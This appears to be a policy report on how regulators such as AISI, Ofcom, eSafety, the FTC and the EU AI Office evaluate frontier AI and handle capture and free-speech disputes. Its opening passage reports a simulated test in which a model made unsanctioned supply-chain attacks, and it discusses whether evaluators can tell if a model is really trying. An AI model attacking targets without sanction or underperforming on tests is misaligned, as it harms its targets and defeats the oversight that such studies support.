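The safer alternative is to simulate the whole environment. AISI did this with language models for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), so nothing Astra did could reach a real target. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. But simulation may make it easier for a model to notice that it is being tested, so evaluators may have to accept some loss of realism in exchange for safety.

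Finally, evaluators have to **judge safety arguments**. A developer might argue that its model is safe to release because it failed every hacking test, the tests resembled real attacks, and the model was trying to pass. An Ofcom official who reads platforms' risk assessments would have practice at spotting a missing step in such an argument. The official would find it harder to assess whether the model was trying, since even researchers have no reliable way to confirm this.

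### Recruitment and pay

The institutions' recruitment reflects these differences.

| Body | Staff | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Researchers and engineers, including former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff | Red-team posts at £65,000 to £145,000 in 2026 |
| US testing centre | Small teams of engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and measurement scientists | No team hiring in late September 2026 |
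| AI Office's safety unit | About 40 people, most with technical backgrounds | 38 more posts proposed for the AI Office as a whole |
| Ofcom | 346 people on online safety in March 2023 | Offers technical experts hands-on work on regulatory problems |
| FTC | Funding for 1,100 full-time posts in 2026 | Sought 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians |

AISI can offer these salaries because it is exempt from the pay framework for government technologists. The base salary for the lowest of its five levels is £39,850, and a "technical allowance" adds at least £25,150. At the top, the allowance makes up almost half of the £145,000. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an offensive security researcher in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI also offers access to models before their release, which few employers outside the AI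 companies can match.

The AI Office's safety specialists come particularly from cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. That background suits the incidents of 2026 well, but it gives little indication of whether the unit could judge a biological risk.

Ofcom says it attracts technical experts by offering them the chance to work on new technology alongside lawyers and policy staff and to influence regulation. This may appeal to someone who wants to see research turned into rules, but is less likely to persuade a specialist who wants to study unreleased models, because Ofcom has none to offer.

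Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's work on harm from algorithms, then co-founded Humane Intelligence, which organises tests of AI models. Chowdhury is the better example of content experience leading to evaluation, because Willner moved to a similar job at a different kind of company. Moves from a content regulator to a government testing institute are harder to find. AISI's advertisement and the early staffing of its Australian counterpart suggest that these institutes recruit from AI companies and from each other.

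### The US testing centre

The US centre shows how easily a government can lose expertise it already has. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and developers submit models to it voluntarily. Its cyber specialists test whether models can find and exploit software flaws, its chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks for scientific models, and another team assesses American and foreign systems before and after release.

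In December 2025 CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in joining through federal hiring, guest research and other arrangements. By the end of September 2026, none of CAISI's teams was hiring, although one still accepted researchers through a fellowship programme. Employees must be US citizens, which excludes many people who could do the work.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in 2027, while IFP, an American think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.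 The centre's funding is about the same as the minimum that Congress reserved for the FTC's work on the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2026.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Supporters of closer ties with the White House hope the centre will gain influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

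Obernolte's bill passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself keep its specialists from leaving.

### Buying in expertise

Regulators do not have to employ every specialist they need. The FTC can hire expert witnesses, Ofcom can require a company to pay for a skilled person's report, and the AI Office can appoint outside evaluators and consult its Scientific Panel. Because there are few frontier developers, an agency might need a virologist for only a few weeks a year, and a good one would be unlikely to accept a permanent job with so little virology work. Contracts also let an agency replace outdated skills faster than it could retrain its staff.

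The argument is strongest for narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains a missing step in a laboratory procedure, and weaker for deciding which questions to ask. Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed a hacking test 300 times. Someone at the agency has to ask how varied the tasks were, whether any known system could have solved them, what tools the model had, how the contractor treated refusals and what evidence there is that the model performed as well as it could. An official who can't ask these questions may pay for a worthless test without realising it.

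Many outside experts have also worked for the companies they would be judging, or hope to do so later, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude some of the best of them. An agency that began looking for a contractor only when a developer announced a model could also use up a thirty-day testing period before anyone ran a test. Arranging contracts and security clearances in advance would help, but the agency would need specialists to choose the contractors.

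A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by borrowing expertise from a government institute, and Ofcom could ask AISI for help more easily than the FTC could ask a centre that has stopped hiring. But a content regulator that took on frontier AI would still need at least a few people who could judge a safety report for themselves, as Frances Kelsey judged the evidence on thalidomide. It would also need the authority to send the report back.

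## Industry codes as cooperation and as capture risk

An agency short of specialists can learn from the companies it regulates, often while working with them on a code of practice. A code turns a broad legal duty, such as protecting children or reducing systemic risk, into steps that a company can follow and an official can check. But a company that helps write those steps can also make them easier for itself. Australia, Britain and the EU give industry very different amounts of control over the text.

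### Who writes the code

| | Australia's online safety codes | Ofcom's codes | EU GPAI Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | Industry associations | Ofcom | 13 independent experts |
| Approved by | eSafety | Ministers and Parliament | European Commission and AI Board |
| Binding? | Yes, once registered | No, but a company must meet the duty some other way | No, but a company must meet the duty some other way |
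| If the draft is too weak | eSafety can write a standard | Ofcom can revise it | The Commission can write common rules |

Australia's Online Safety Act requires the eSafety commissioner to ask industry for a draft code first. The commissioner can register the draft if it provides "appropriate community safeguards", and can impose a standard only if it does not. Parliament can strike down a standard but not an industry code, as eSafety explains, so rules written by companies get less parliamentary scrutiny than those written by the commissioner.

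In Britain, Ofcom drafts the codes. It consults groups representing users and victims, as well as companies, which can argue against a measure but don't control the draft. Ofcom then sends the text to the secretary of state, who puts it before Parliament. Ofcom submitted changes to its children's code this way on 12 June 2026, according to DSIT's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026).

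The EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice falls between these two models. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts wrote it. More than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts, and model providers also had their own workshops with the experts.

### The Australian codes on AI chatbots

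Australia's first set of codes covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse. In February 2023, Inman Grant (2023) warned the drafters of the search engine code that she intended to impose a standard if she could not register their text. That June, she registered five of the eight codes and refused two. According to eSafety, one rejected draft did not require storage services such as iCloud and OneDrive to detect known child abuse material, and the other exempted email and some partly encrypted messaging services.

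The eSafety Commissioner held back the industry's code for search engines because Microsoft and Google were adding generative AI to theirs. She said in eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* that the original code "would have been out of date before it commenced". The industry associations rewrote it to cover the risk that people would use the new AI features to create child sexual abuse material.

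One of the refused codes covered "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many websites and apps and some services that deploy or distribute AI models. eSafety wrote a standard for these services instead, so its later actions over nudification tools and the models on Hugging Face relied on rules written by eSafety rather than by the industry.

The second set of codes, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, also covers companion chatbots. According to its *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), eSafety asked five associations in July 2024 to draft the codes by that December. They obtained two extensions and submitted their drafts in February and March 2025.

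In April, Inman Grant told the industry that its draft codes were too weak. They left parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default, lacked age checks in several important places and did too little about chatbots that simulated sexual interactions with children. eSafety had raised similar concerns about earlier drafts since October 2024.

The associations submitted revised codes in May, but the chatbot measures still did not cover chatbot features in social media and messaging services. eSafety objected again in June. The associations then closed that gap, and eSafety registered the last six codes on 9 September 2025. Most provisions of these codes took effect on 9 March 2026. A service that adds a chatbot must now assess the risk that children will use it to generate age-restricted material, including sexually explicit conversations. The service needs age checks if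 the risk is high, but can use other systems to prevent such material if the risk is lower.

eSafety could register all nine of the second set of codes, so it did not have to write any standards. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, Inman Grant called this evidence that co-regulation can succeed. The associations were pleased too, as their statement *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025) shows, but a captured regulator and the industry it served would also have praised the result.

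### The EU code's safety and security chapter

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) points out. The code's safety and security chapter explains how to do this. Its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models.

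Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework that explains how it will manage severe risks and what level of risk it will accept. It then tests the model for the AI Act's main systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced them. It must also protect the model from theft and make specific people responsible for overseeing and managing the risks.

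The developer sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The report is generally due by the time the model goes on the market, so the office may have little time to read it before customers start using the model. Serious incidents have separate deadlines, such as five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the code, especially the copyright rules.

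Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that have not signed the code must demonstrate compliance by other means.

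Signing has practical benefits. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information, as Christoph notes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected smaller fines.

### What regulators learn, and from which companies

Drafting a code gives a regulator contacts in industry, but they may not be the ones it needs to oversee frontier AI. eSafety dealt mainly with industry associations, whose policy staff passed its objections on to their members. Those contacts would help eSafety reach a company's lawyer quickly, but perhaps not the engineer who tested a model. The EU code created a more direct channel, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office.

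The regulator can also gain technical knowledge, because a company that calls a measure impossible has to explain why. Ofcom is well placed to check such explanations because it can use its powers to demand information while preparing a code. eSafety can check an industry association's claims against its own research and companies' answers to its notices. The independent experts who drafted the EU code had no power to demand documents from developers.

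**Early warning** of companies' plans is harder to obtain. eSafety had worked with the industry on codes since mid-2021, but the search code still had to be rewritten after Microsoft and Google announced their AI plans. There is no public evidence that the companies told eSafety first. For frontier models, the AI Act is more useful than the code because it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold.

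The EU code's main strength is that it encourages regular disclosure. Developers who regularly send model reports to the AI Office have to keep records and assign someone to answer its questions. The Australian codes encourage similar habits, but for reporting on children's access to harmful material.

| AI developer | Named in Australian code drafting | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Signed |
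| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | No | Signed |
| xAI | Only through X | Signed the safety chapter |

DIGI is the main association for digital platforms in Australia. Its members in 2025 included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Information Age's *X suspended by Australian tech lobby over unpaid fees* (2025). A consumer electronics association represented Amazon. DIGI suspended X over unpaid fees in June 2025, while the associations were still revising the codes. X, which xAI had bought earlier that year, later paid.

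Capital Brief's *OpenAI becomes Tech Council member as it expands in Australia* reports that OpenAI later joined another industry body, the Tech Council of Australia. The council does not contribute to online safety codes. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Australian Government (2026) in April, with goals that include keeping Australians safe. Both developers therefore have ways to reach the government outside eSafety's codes. A regulator that inherited eSafety's contacts would know Google and Microsoft fairly well but would have to build relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic almost from scratch.

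### Testing for capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. Capture can happen without bribery if officials want jobs in the industry, depend on it for information or accept rules that suit its largest companies.

**The revolving door** is the movement of staff between regulators and industry. Inman Grant worked for Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe before she became commissioner. As commissioner, she rejected a draft code that would have spared Microsoft's OneDrive from checking for known abuse material, and her office fined X, formerly Twitter. One official's record proves little, but a study of Australian nursing home inspectors is also somewhat reassuring. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found that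 identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems and being reluctant to get tough were only weakly related to one another. The risk could be greater in frontier AI, where a few developers employ many of the experts.

**Dependence on industry information** was a risk in the Australian process because the associations ran the public consultation on their own drafts. But eSafety also had its own research and the companies' answers to its notices, which showed that 80 percent of Australian children aged 8 to 12 used social media, although most services set a minimum age of 13. It therefore did not have to rely on the companies' claim that asking users their age was enough.

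A frontier AI regulator will learn most of what it knows about a new model from the developer's own tests, unless it runs or commissions others. The EU has promised fewer information requests to companies that sign its code, which could make this dependence worse. So far, signing does not seem to have protected anyone from scrutiny, since the Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks.

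The best evidence of rules shaped to suit incumbents comes from Australia's draft industry codes. ChildFund Australia's *Co-regulation fails young people* (2022) compared them with codes that regulators had written elsewhere. The industry drafts would have required the most private account settings only for children under 16, while the regulators' codes protected everyone under 18. The charity also cited a poll in which just 21 percent of adults trusted social media companies to write their own codes.

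The chatbot measures followed a similar pattern. The May 2025 drafts covered standalone companion apps, but not the same features inside social networks and messaging services, where several association members do much of their business. This could have been an oversight, since the associations wrote separate codes for different kinds of service. Either way, the omission favoured the associations' members over companion apps such as Character.AI and Chai, which eSafety and Information Age do not name as members. eSafety's objection removed that advantage.

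The EU code may also suit established developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's safety measures with the policies of leading companies. Some of these companies had written risk frameworks before the code existed and could adapt them, while a new competitor would have to write its own. But the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so it should not burden most small developers. Meta's refusal to sign is also hard to reconcile with a simple story of capture, because Meta is a large incumbent and considered the code too demanding.

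Lobbying is difficult to measure. DIGI told eSafety that its members had "considerable concern" about a new safety standard and complained of a lack of consultation. X sued over the standard in May 2025. Companies do not usually sue a regulator that is giving them what they want. But disputes like this show only the lobbying that became public, and *Australia*, by SOMO, a research group critical of large companies, describes the country's lobbying transparency as weak.

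Enforcement could provide better evidence, but the chatbot measures had been in force for only nine months by early December 2026. A court penalty in a contested case could take much longer, as it did in eSafety's case against Anthony Rotondo. A slow penalty is less worrying than a regulator that does not investigate at all, or investigates only small companies that had no part in writing the code.

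### Speed and the power to refuse

Supporters of codes argue that they can change faster than statutes. For example, the associations rewrote the Australian search code for generative AI in about three months. Australia's codes also applied to companion chatbots from March 2026, while some chatbots in Britain remained outside the Online Safety Act. But the codes could cover companion chatbots only because Australia's Act already applied to a very broad range of services.

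Starting a code from scratch takes longer. The first Australian codes took more than two years to come into force, and the second set took 20 months from eSafety's request to the start of the chatbot rules. That is still quicker than the duty of care, which the government announced in 2024 and Parliament passed in November 2026. *Australian online hate code pitched as bridge to digital duty of care* (Maguire, 2026) reports that in July 2026 eSafety wanted to make a voluntary code on online hate mandatory until the new law was ready.

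The power to refuse a code gives industry a reason to improve it. eSafety showed the associations in 2023 that it would use this power, and two years later they strengthened their chatbot measures after it objected. But a regulator that refuses a code has to write a standard and defend it in Parliament and perhaps in court, while children go without the new protections. An agency under pressure to show results may accept a mediocre draft instead.

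A frontier AI regulator's threat to write its own technical standard would be credible only if its staff were able to write one. If they depended on developers to explain how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, the developers would know that the regulator was unlikely to produce a better draft than theirs.

Australia is moving away from codes written by industry. Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a Senate committee report, notes that many witnesses doubted the codes would be effective and recommends a duty of care. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposed that the minister, or eSafety at the minister's direction, make binding rules that Parliament could strike down. The draft law would replace the existing codes, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, but the government wanted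 them to serve as a baseline for the new rules. Companies would no longer control the drafting, but what they had agreed to in the codes would still shape the new rules.

### How to tell cooperation from capture

Frequent meetings and friendly press releases are consistent with both cooperation and capture. Comparing a regulator's written objections with the final code is a better test. If the regulator asked for 20 changes and obtained 15, the process probably worked if those were the 15 that mattered most, and probably failed if they were only the ones that cost companies nothing. Regulators should therefore publish each draft, their objections and the reasons for dropping any objection.

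In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations. That would be practical for rules on children's accounts. In frontier AI, a few independent experts bound to secrecy might have to take the groups' place.

The AI Office could also publish how many questions it sends to signatories and to other companies. Suppose it sent Meta ten questions in a year and OpenAI only two. This would be reasonable if OpenAI had already answered the other eight in its reports. But if outside evaluators then found serious weaknesses that OpenAI had left out, and the office still did not ask it for more information, the office's trust in the code would look much more like capture.

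## Free-speech opposition and the standing of online safety regulators

A regulator can lose its standing if people come to see it as a censor, even if it avoids capture by industry. Civil-liberties groups object that removal duties lead platforms to take down lawful speech, whichever government imposes them. US officials and some American companies object that foreign regulators are deciding what Americans may say. The two camps sometimes oppose the same law, but the civil-liberties groups are just as wary of the US government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), for example, criticises British online safety rules and has also drawn attention to a bill that would let people sue US federal officials who coerce platforms or AI providers over lawful speech (McKinney, 2026, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*).

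### Lawful speech and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Some critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act had campaigned for a law against NCII. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of image abuse, wanted the criminal offence but opposed the removal duty, partly because the duty is broader than the offence. The criminal section exempts images on a matter of public concern, but the removal section does not. A politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy photograph, and the platform would have 48 hours to decide whether the demand was valid.

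The penalties also favour removal, because the Act punishes a platform for wrongly keeping an image but not for wrongly deleting one. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal. American copyright law has a similar removal process, but it lets the poster file a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly file false requests liable for damages. Even with those safeguards, researchers who sampled 108 million copyright requests in 2016 considered nearly 30 percent questionable. Most of the requests came from automated systems, so the figure may not hold for requests that victims write themselves.

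President Trump gave the critics another argument in March 2025, when he told Congress he planned to use the law for himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters reply that slow removal does lasting harm. Fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, the bill's sponsor, contacted the company. Supporters add that the law covers a narrow category of images and that each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois upheld criminal laws against sharing such images in 2019. Those rulings help the Act's criminal section more than its removal duty, because a prosecutor has to prove the offence, while a platform acts on an allegation. The House of Representatives passed the Act by 409 votes to 2.

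No platform appears to have had to raise these objections in court yet. The best evidence for either side would be how many requests platforms receive, refuse and get wrong, but the Act does not require them to publish these numbers.

In Britain the same groups focus on age checks. Paige Collings and Jillian York objected in Techdirt's *online safety act* series in July 2026 that people of all ages must now prove how old they are, and that no reliable method of doing so protects their privacy.

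### The American campaign against foreign regulators

The message boards 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, after the regulator demanded 4chan's risk assessment and revenue figures. According to *dear ofcom your case is legally void*, a timeline of the dispute by the law firm Katten, 4chan argued that Ofcom should have served its demands through a US-UK treaty instead of by email, and that the demands violated the US Constitution and the American law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts.

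Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign state, is immune from such suits. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, notes that he did not decide the free-speech question. The forums could raise it if Ofcom asked an American court to enforce its fines, which for 4chan total about £546,000. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's observation that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, but the judge's observation supports his claim that Ofcom would struggle to collect the fines.

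Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, came close to accepting this in October. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that she told MPs companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's annual report listed 18 fines, perhaps because it counts multiple penalties against one company separately. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users, which protects people in Britain, but three were still operating unchanged.

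The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chair, Jim Jordan, has been the main critic in Congress. Reason (2026) reports that in July 2025 Jordan accused British regulators of threatening to censor the American companies Reddit and Rumble. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) says a committee report documented more than 100 closed-door meetings in which European regulators pressed companies to change their moderation rules. Such meetings are weak evidence of coercion, and the committee's majority had already taken a side. But platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide, so a European demand can change what Americans see.

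The committee approved a bill in February 2025 to bar or deport foreign officials who censor Americans, but the full House does not appear to have passed it. The more ambitious GRANITE Act, introduced in August 2026, would forbid American courts from enforcing foreign censorship orders. It would also remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, although a plaintiff who won could get only a declaration that the order was unenforceable. An earlier version in Wyoming offered $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supports the federal bill, which will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it. A Democrat is due to replace Jordan as chairman the same month.

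In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to comply with such laws could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. He later reminded at least six of those companies, including Apple and Meta, that US law requires them to remove intimate images within 48 hours. In theory the FTC could pursue the same company both for censoring Americans to comply with foreign law and for failing to remove images as US law requires. It does not appear to have brought a case based on the 2025 warning.

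On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner responsible for the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate would soon publish its estimates of Grok's images. None of the five was a serving regulator. Ahmed, a legal US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The State Department does not appear to have lifted the bans.

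In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to the EU's General Court to support X's challenge to its €120 million fine. According to the department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), X's case is the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach that court. The department argued that the Commission had exceeded its territorial authority and ignored the legal separation between a company and its owner. ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman replied that it had "a solid case" and a sovereign right to make its own laws. The court does not appear to have ruled on the application. An earlier US attempt to join Apple's challenge to a €13 billion Irish tax bill failed, according to 杨's *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼，指责欧盟监管越权*.

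### X and the other platforms in court

X's longest dispute with eSafety was over the February 2023 notice asking questions about child sexual abuse material, and had little to do with censorship. X lost its appeal in July 2025 (eSafety, *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*). In May 2026, more than three years after the notice, X admitted the breach and agreed to pay A$650,000. The maximum was A$687,500, according to The Nightly's *X Corp fined $650k for failing to respond to eSafety Commissioner notice*.

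X won its other recent case. eSafety had tried to apply its messaging standard to X as well as the industry's social media code. In August 2026 the Federal Court held that a service can belong to only one category, so only the code applies to X (Australasian Lawyer, *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard*, 2026).

Meta, TikTok and X also challenged Ofcom's demand for moderation data, including how many users had seen harmful content. They lost in the High Court on 30 October 2026 (The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026)). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the companies had failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome. Three weeks earlier, X had lost a case in Ireland over how the media regulator there handles users' complaints (The Irish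 Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026)).

The regulators have won most of these cases. The companies often argued about jurisdiction, definitions or cost, and a frontier AI developer could raise the same arguments just as easily.

### Systems and individual posts

Regulators answer the charge of censorship by saying that they judge a platform's systems and leave decisions about particular posts to the company. When Ofcom opened its case over Grok, it said that it was "not a censor" and that it did not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Regulators' orders support this claim to different degrees.

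| Regulator | Order or duty | Who selects the material? |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Fines on 4chan over age checks, risk assessment and terms of service | Nobody; the fines concern procedures |
| European Commission | Fine on X over checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' data | Nobody; the fine concerns design and access |
| FTC | Removal of NCII within 48 hours | The person shown |
| eSafety | Notices about child abuse material | Nobody; the notices ask for information |
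| eSafety | Removal notices | eSafety |

Ofcom's claim that it does not regulate individual posts is well supported, since its fines on 4chan did not depend on any single post. However, a platform that fears a fine may remove lawful material to be safe. Ofcom can also ask a court to block a whole site, including every lawful post on it.

eSafety cannot make the same claim about all its work, because Parliament gave it the power to order removals. In 2024 it told X to take down a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the video in Australia, but eSafety wanted it hidden worldwide. A judge refused to extend a temporary order to that effect, and eSafety dropped the case. In another case, it ordered X to remove a post insulting a transgender man, and a tribunal overturned the order in July 2025. These two cases gave eSafety's opponents better evidence than anything in its notices to AI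 companies.

The distinction can also blur in a case about systems. In July 2026 eSafety sued Telegram for failing to meet its systemic duties. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026) reports that the evidence includes known videos of the Christchurch and Buffalo shootings. eSafety has to point to particular videos to prove that the detection system failed. Using videos this way seems reasonable when they show murders and the authorities had already identified them, but it would be more troubling with disputed political speech.

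The Commission's weak point has been informal pressure. In August 2024, before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the DSA. The Commission said its president had not agreed to the letter. The letter contained no orders, but X was under investigation and could hardly treat it as casual advice.

### Public support

Polls in Britain and Australia have found majority support for these laws, despite the lawsuits against them. Shortly after Britain's age checks took effect in July 2025, YouGov found that 69 percent of Britons supported them, though most doubted the checks would work. In November 2024, YouGov found that 77 percent of Australians favoured banning under-16s from social media.

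Support for regulating AI is at least as strong. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and 88 percent thought it important that the government or a regulator could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Gallup found the same year that 80 percent of adults in the United States wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if the rules slowed development.

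These polls measured approval of rules, not trust in the agencies that enforce them or views on whether an online safety regulator should supervise frontier developers. Someone who supports age checks on pornography may have no opinion about Ofcom's ability to judge a cyberattack test. The results do suggest that a legislature has room to act despite loud opposition.

### Compelled disclosure in American law

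A regulator that takes on frontier AI oversight may face the same free-speech objections there, depending partly on what it requires. A rule about what a model may say, such as the FTC's proposed policy on accuracy, is open to the same objections as a rule about posts. Duties to test whether a model can help with a biological attack, or to report that an agent has escaped, do not restrict the model's answers to lawful questions.

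Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not ready to give the same protection to Character.AI's output, in a case about a teenager who killed himself after using the chatbot.

Testing and reporting rules raise the separate question of when a government can make a company speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, as long as the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. The Court limited this power in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to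 abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

California has lost two recent cases on disclosures about content. One of its laws made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take a public position on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had already ruled against a requirement that companies assess the risk of children seeing harmful material.

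A law requiring a developer to report how many of 40 hacking tasks its model completed would have a good chance under *Zauderer*, because the number is a fact about a product, like a crash-test result. If the law also required the developer to assess whether its model manipulates voters, the developer would have to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, and a court might find that requirement closer to the California cases. The EU's AI Act counts large-scale manipulation among its systemic risks, so even frontier rules can reach disputed speech.

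Confidential reporting requirements should withstand free-speech challenges better than requirements to publish. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the SEC, noting that the reports were not made to the public. A developer might therefore have a better case against the requirement in California's SB 53 to publish a safety framework than against its requirement to report incidents confidentially. xAI has already sued California over another law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing in part that it compels speech.

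An order blocking a model's release would be harder to defend than a reporting duty. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does. The ruling would help a regulator defend a blocking order based on evidence that the model had a dangerous capability, but would be of little use if the regulator objected to the views expressed in its output.

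These cases bind American governments, not Ofcom or the Commission. They would matter more abroad if Congress passed the GRANITE Act. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the Act's definition of a censorship law includes forced disclosures that would reasonably chill expression. R Street reads the definition as also requiring a conflict with the First Amendment. If R Street is right, a demand for hacking test results would probably fall outside the definition, but a developer could still spend months arguing the point.

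### Agency reputation and foreign jurisdiction

One view is that frontier AI rules would be contested from the start if a contested agency enforced them. Ofcom's opponents already have lawyers, draft bills and grievances, and they could attack its first notice to an AI developer without understanding the biological risks it addressed. X's reaction to a recent Australian plan supports this view. The government wanted to give eSafety stronger information-gathering powers to enforce its social media age limit. X called the powers unfair and said they undermined US law, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk’s X Says Australia Social Media Ban Crackdown Undermines International Law* (2026). The information-gathering powers became part of the larger dispute because of the law and the agency behind them.

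The opposing view is that any foreign regulator of American developers would meet this resistance. The Justice Department's arguments about territory and corporate ownership would also apply to a fine under the AI Act. The White House also asked developers to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which has never regulated online posts.

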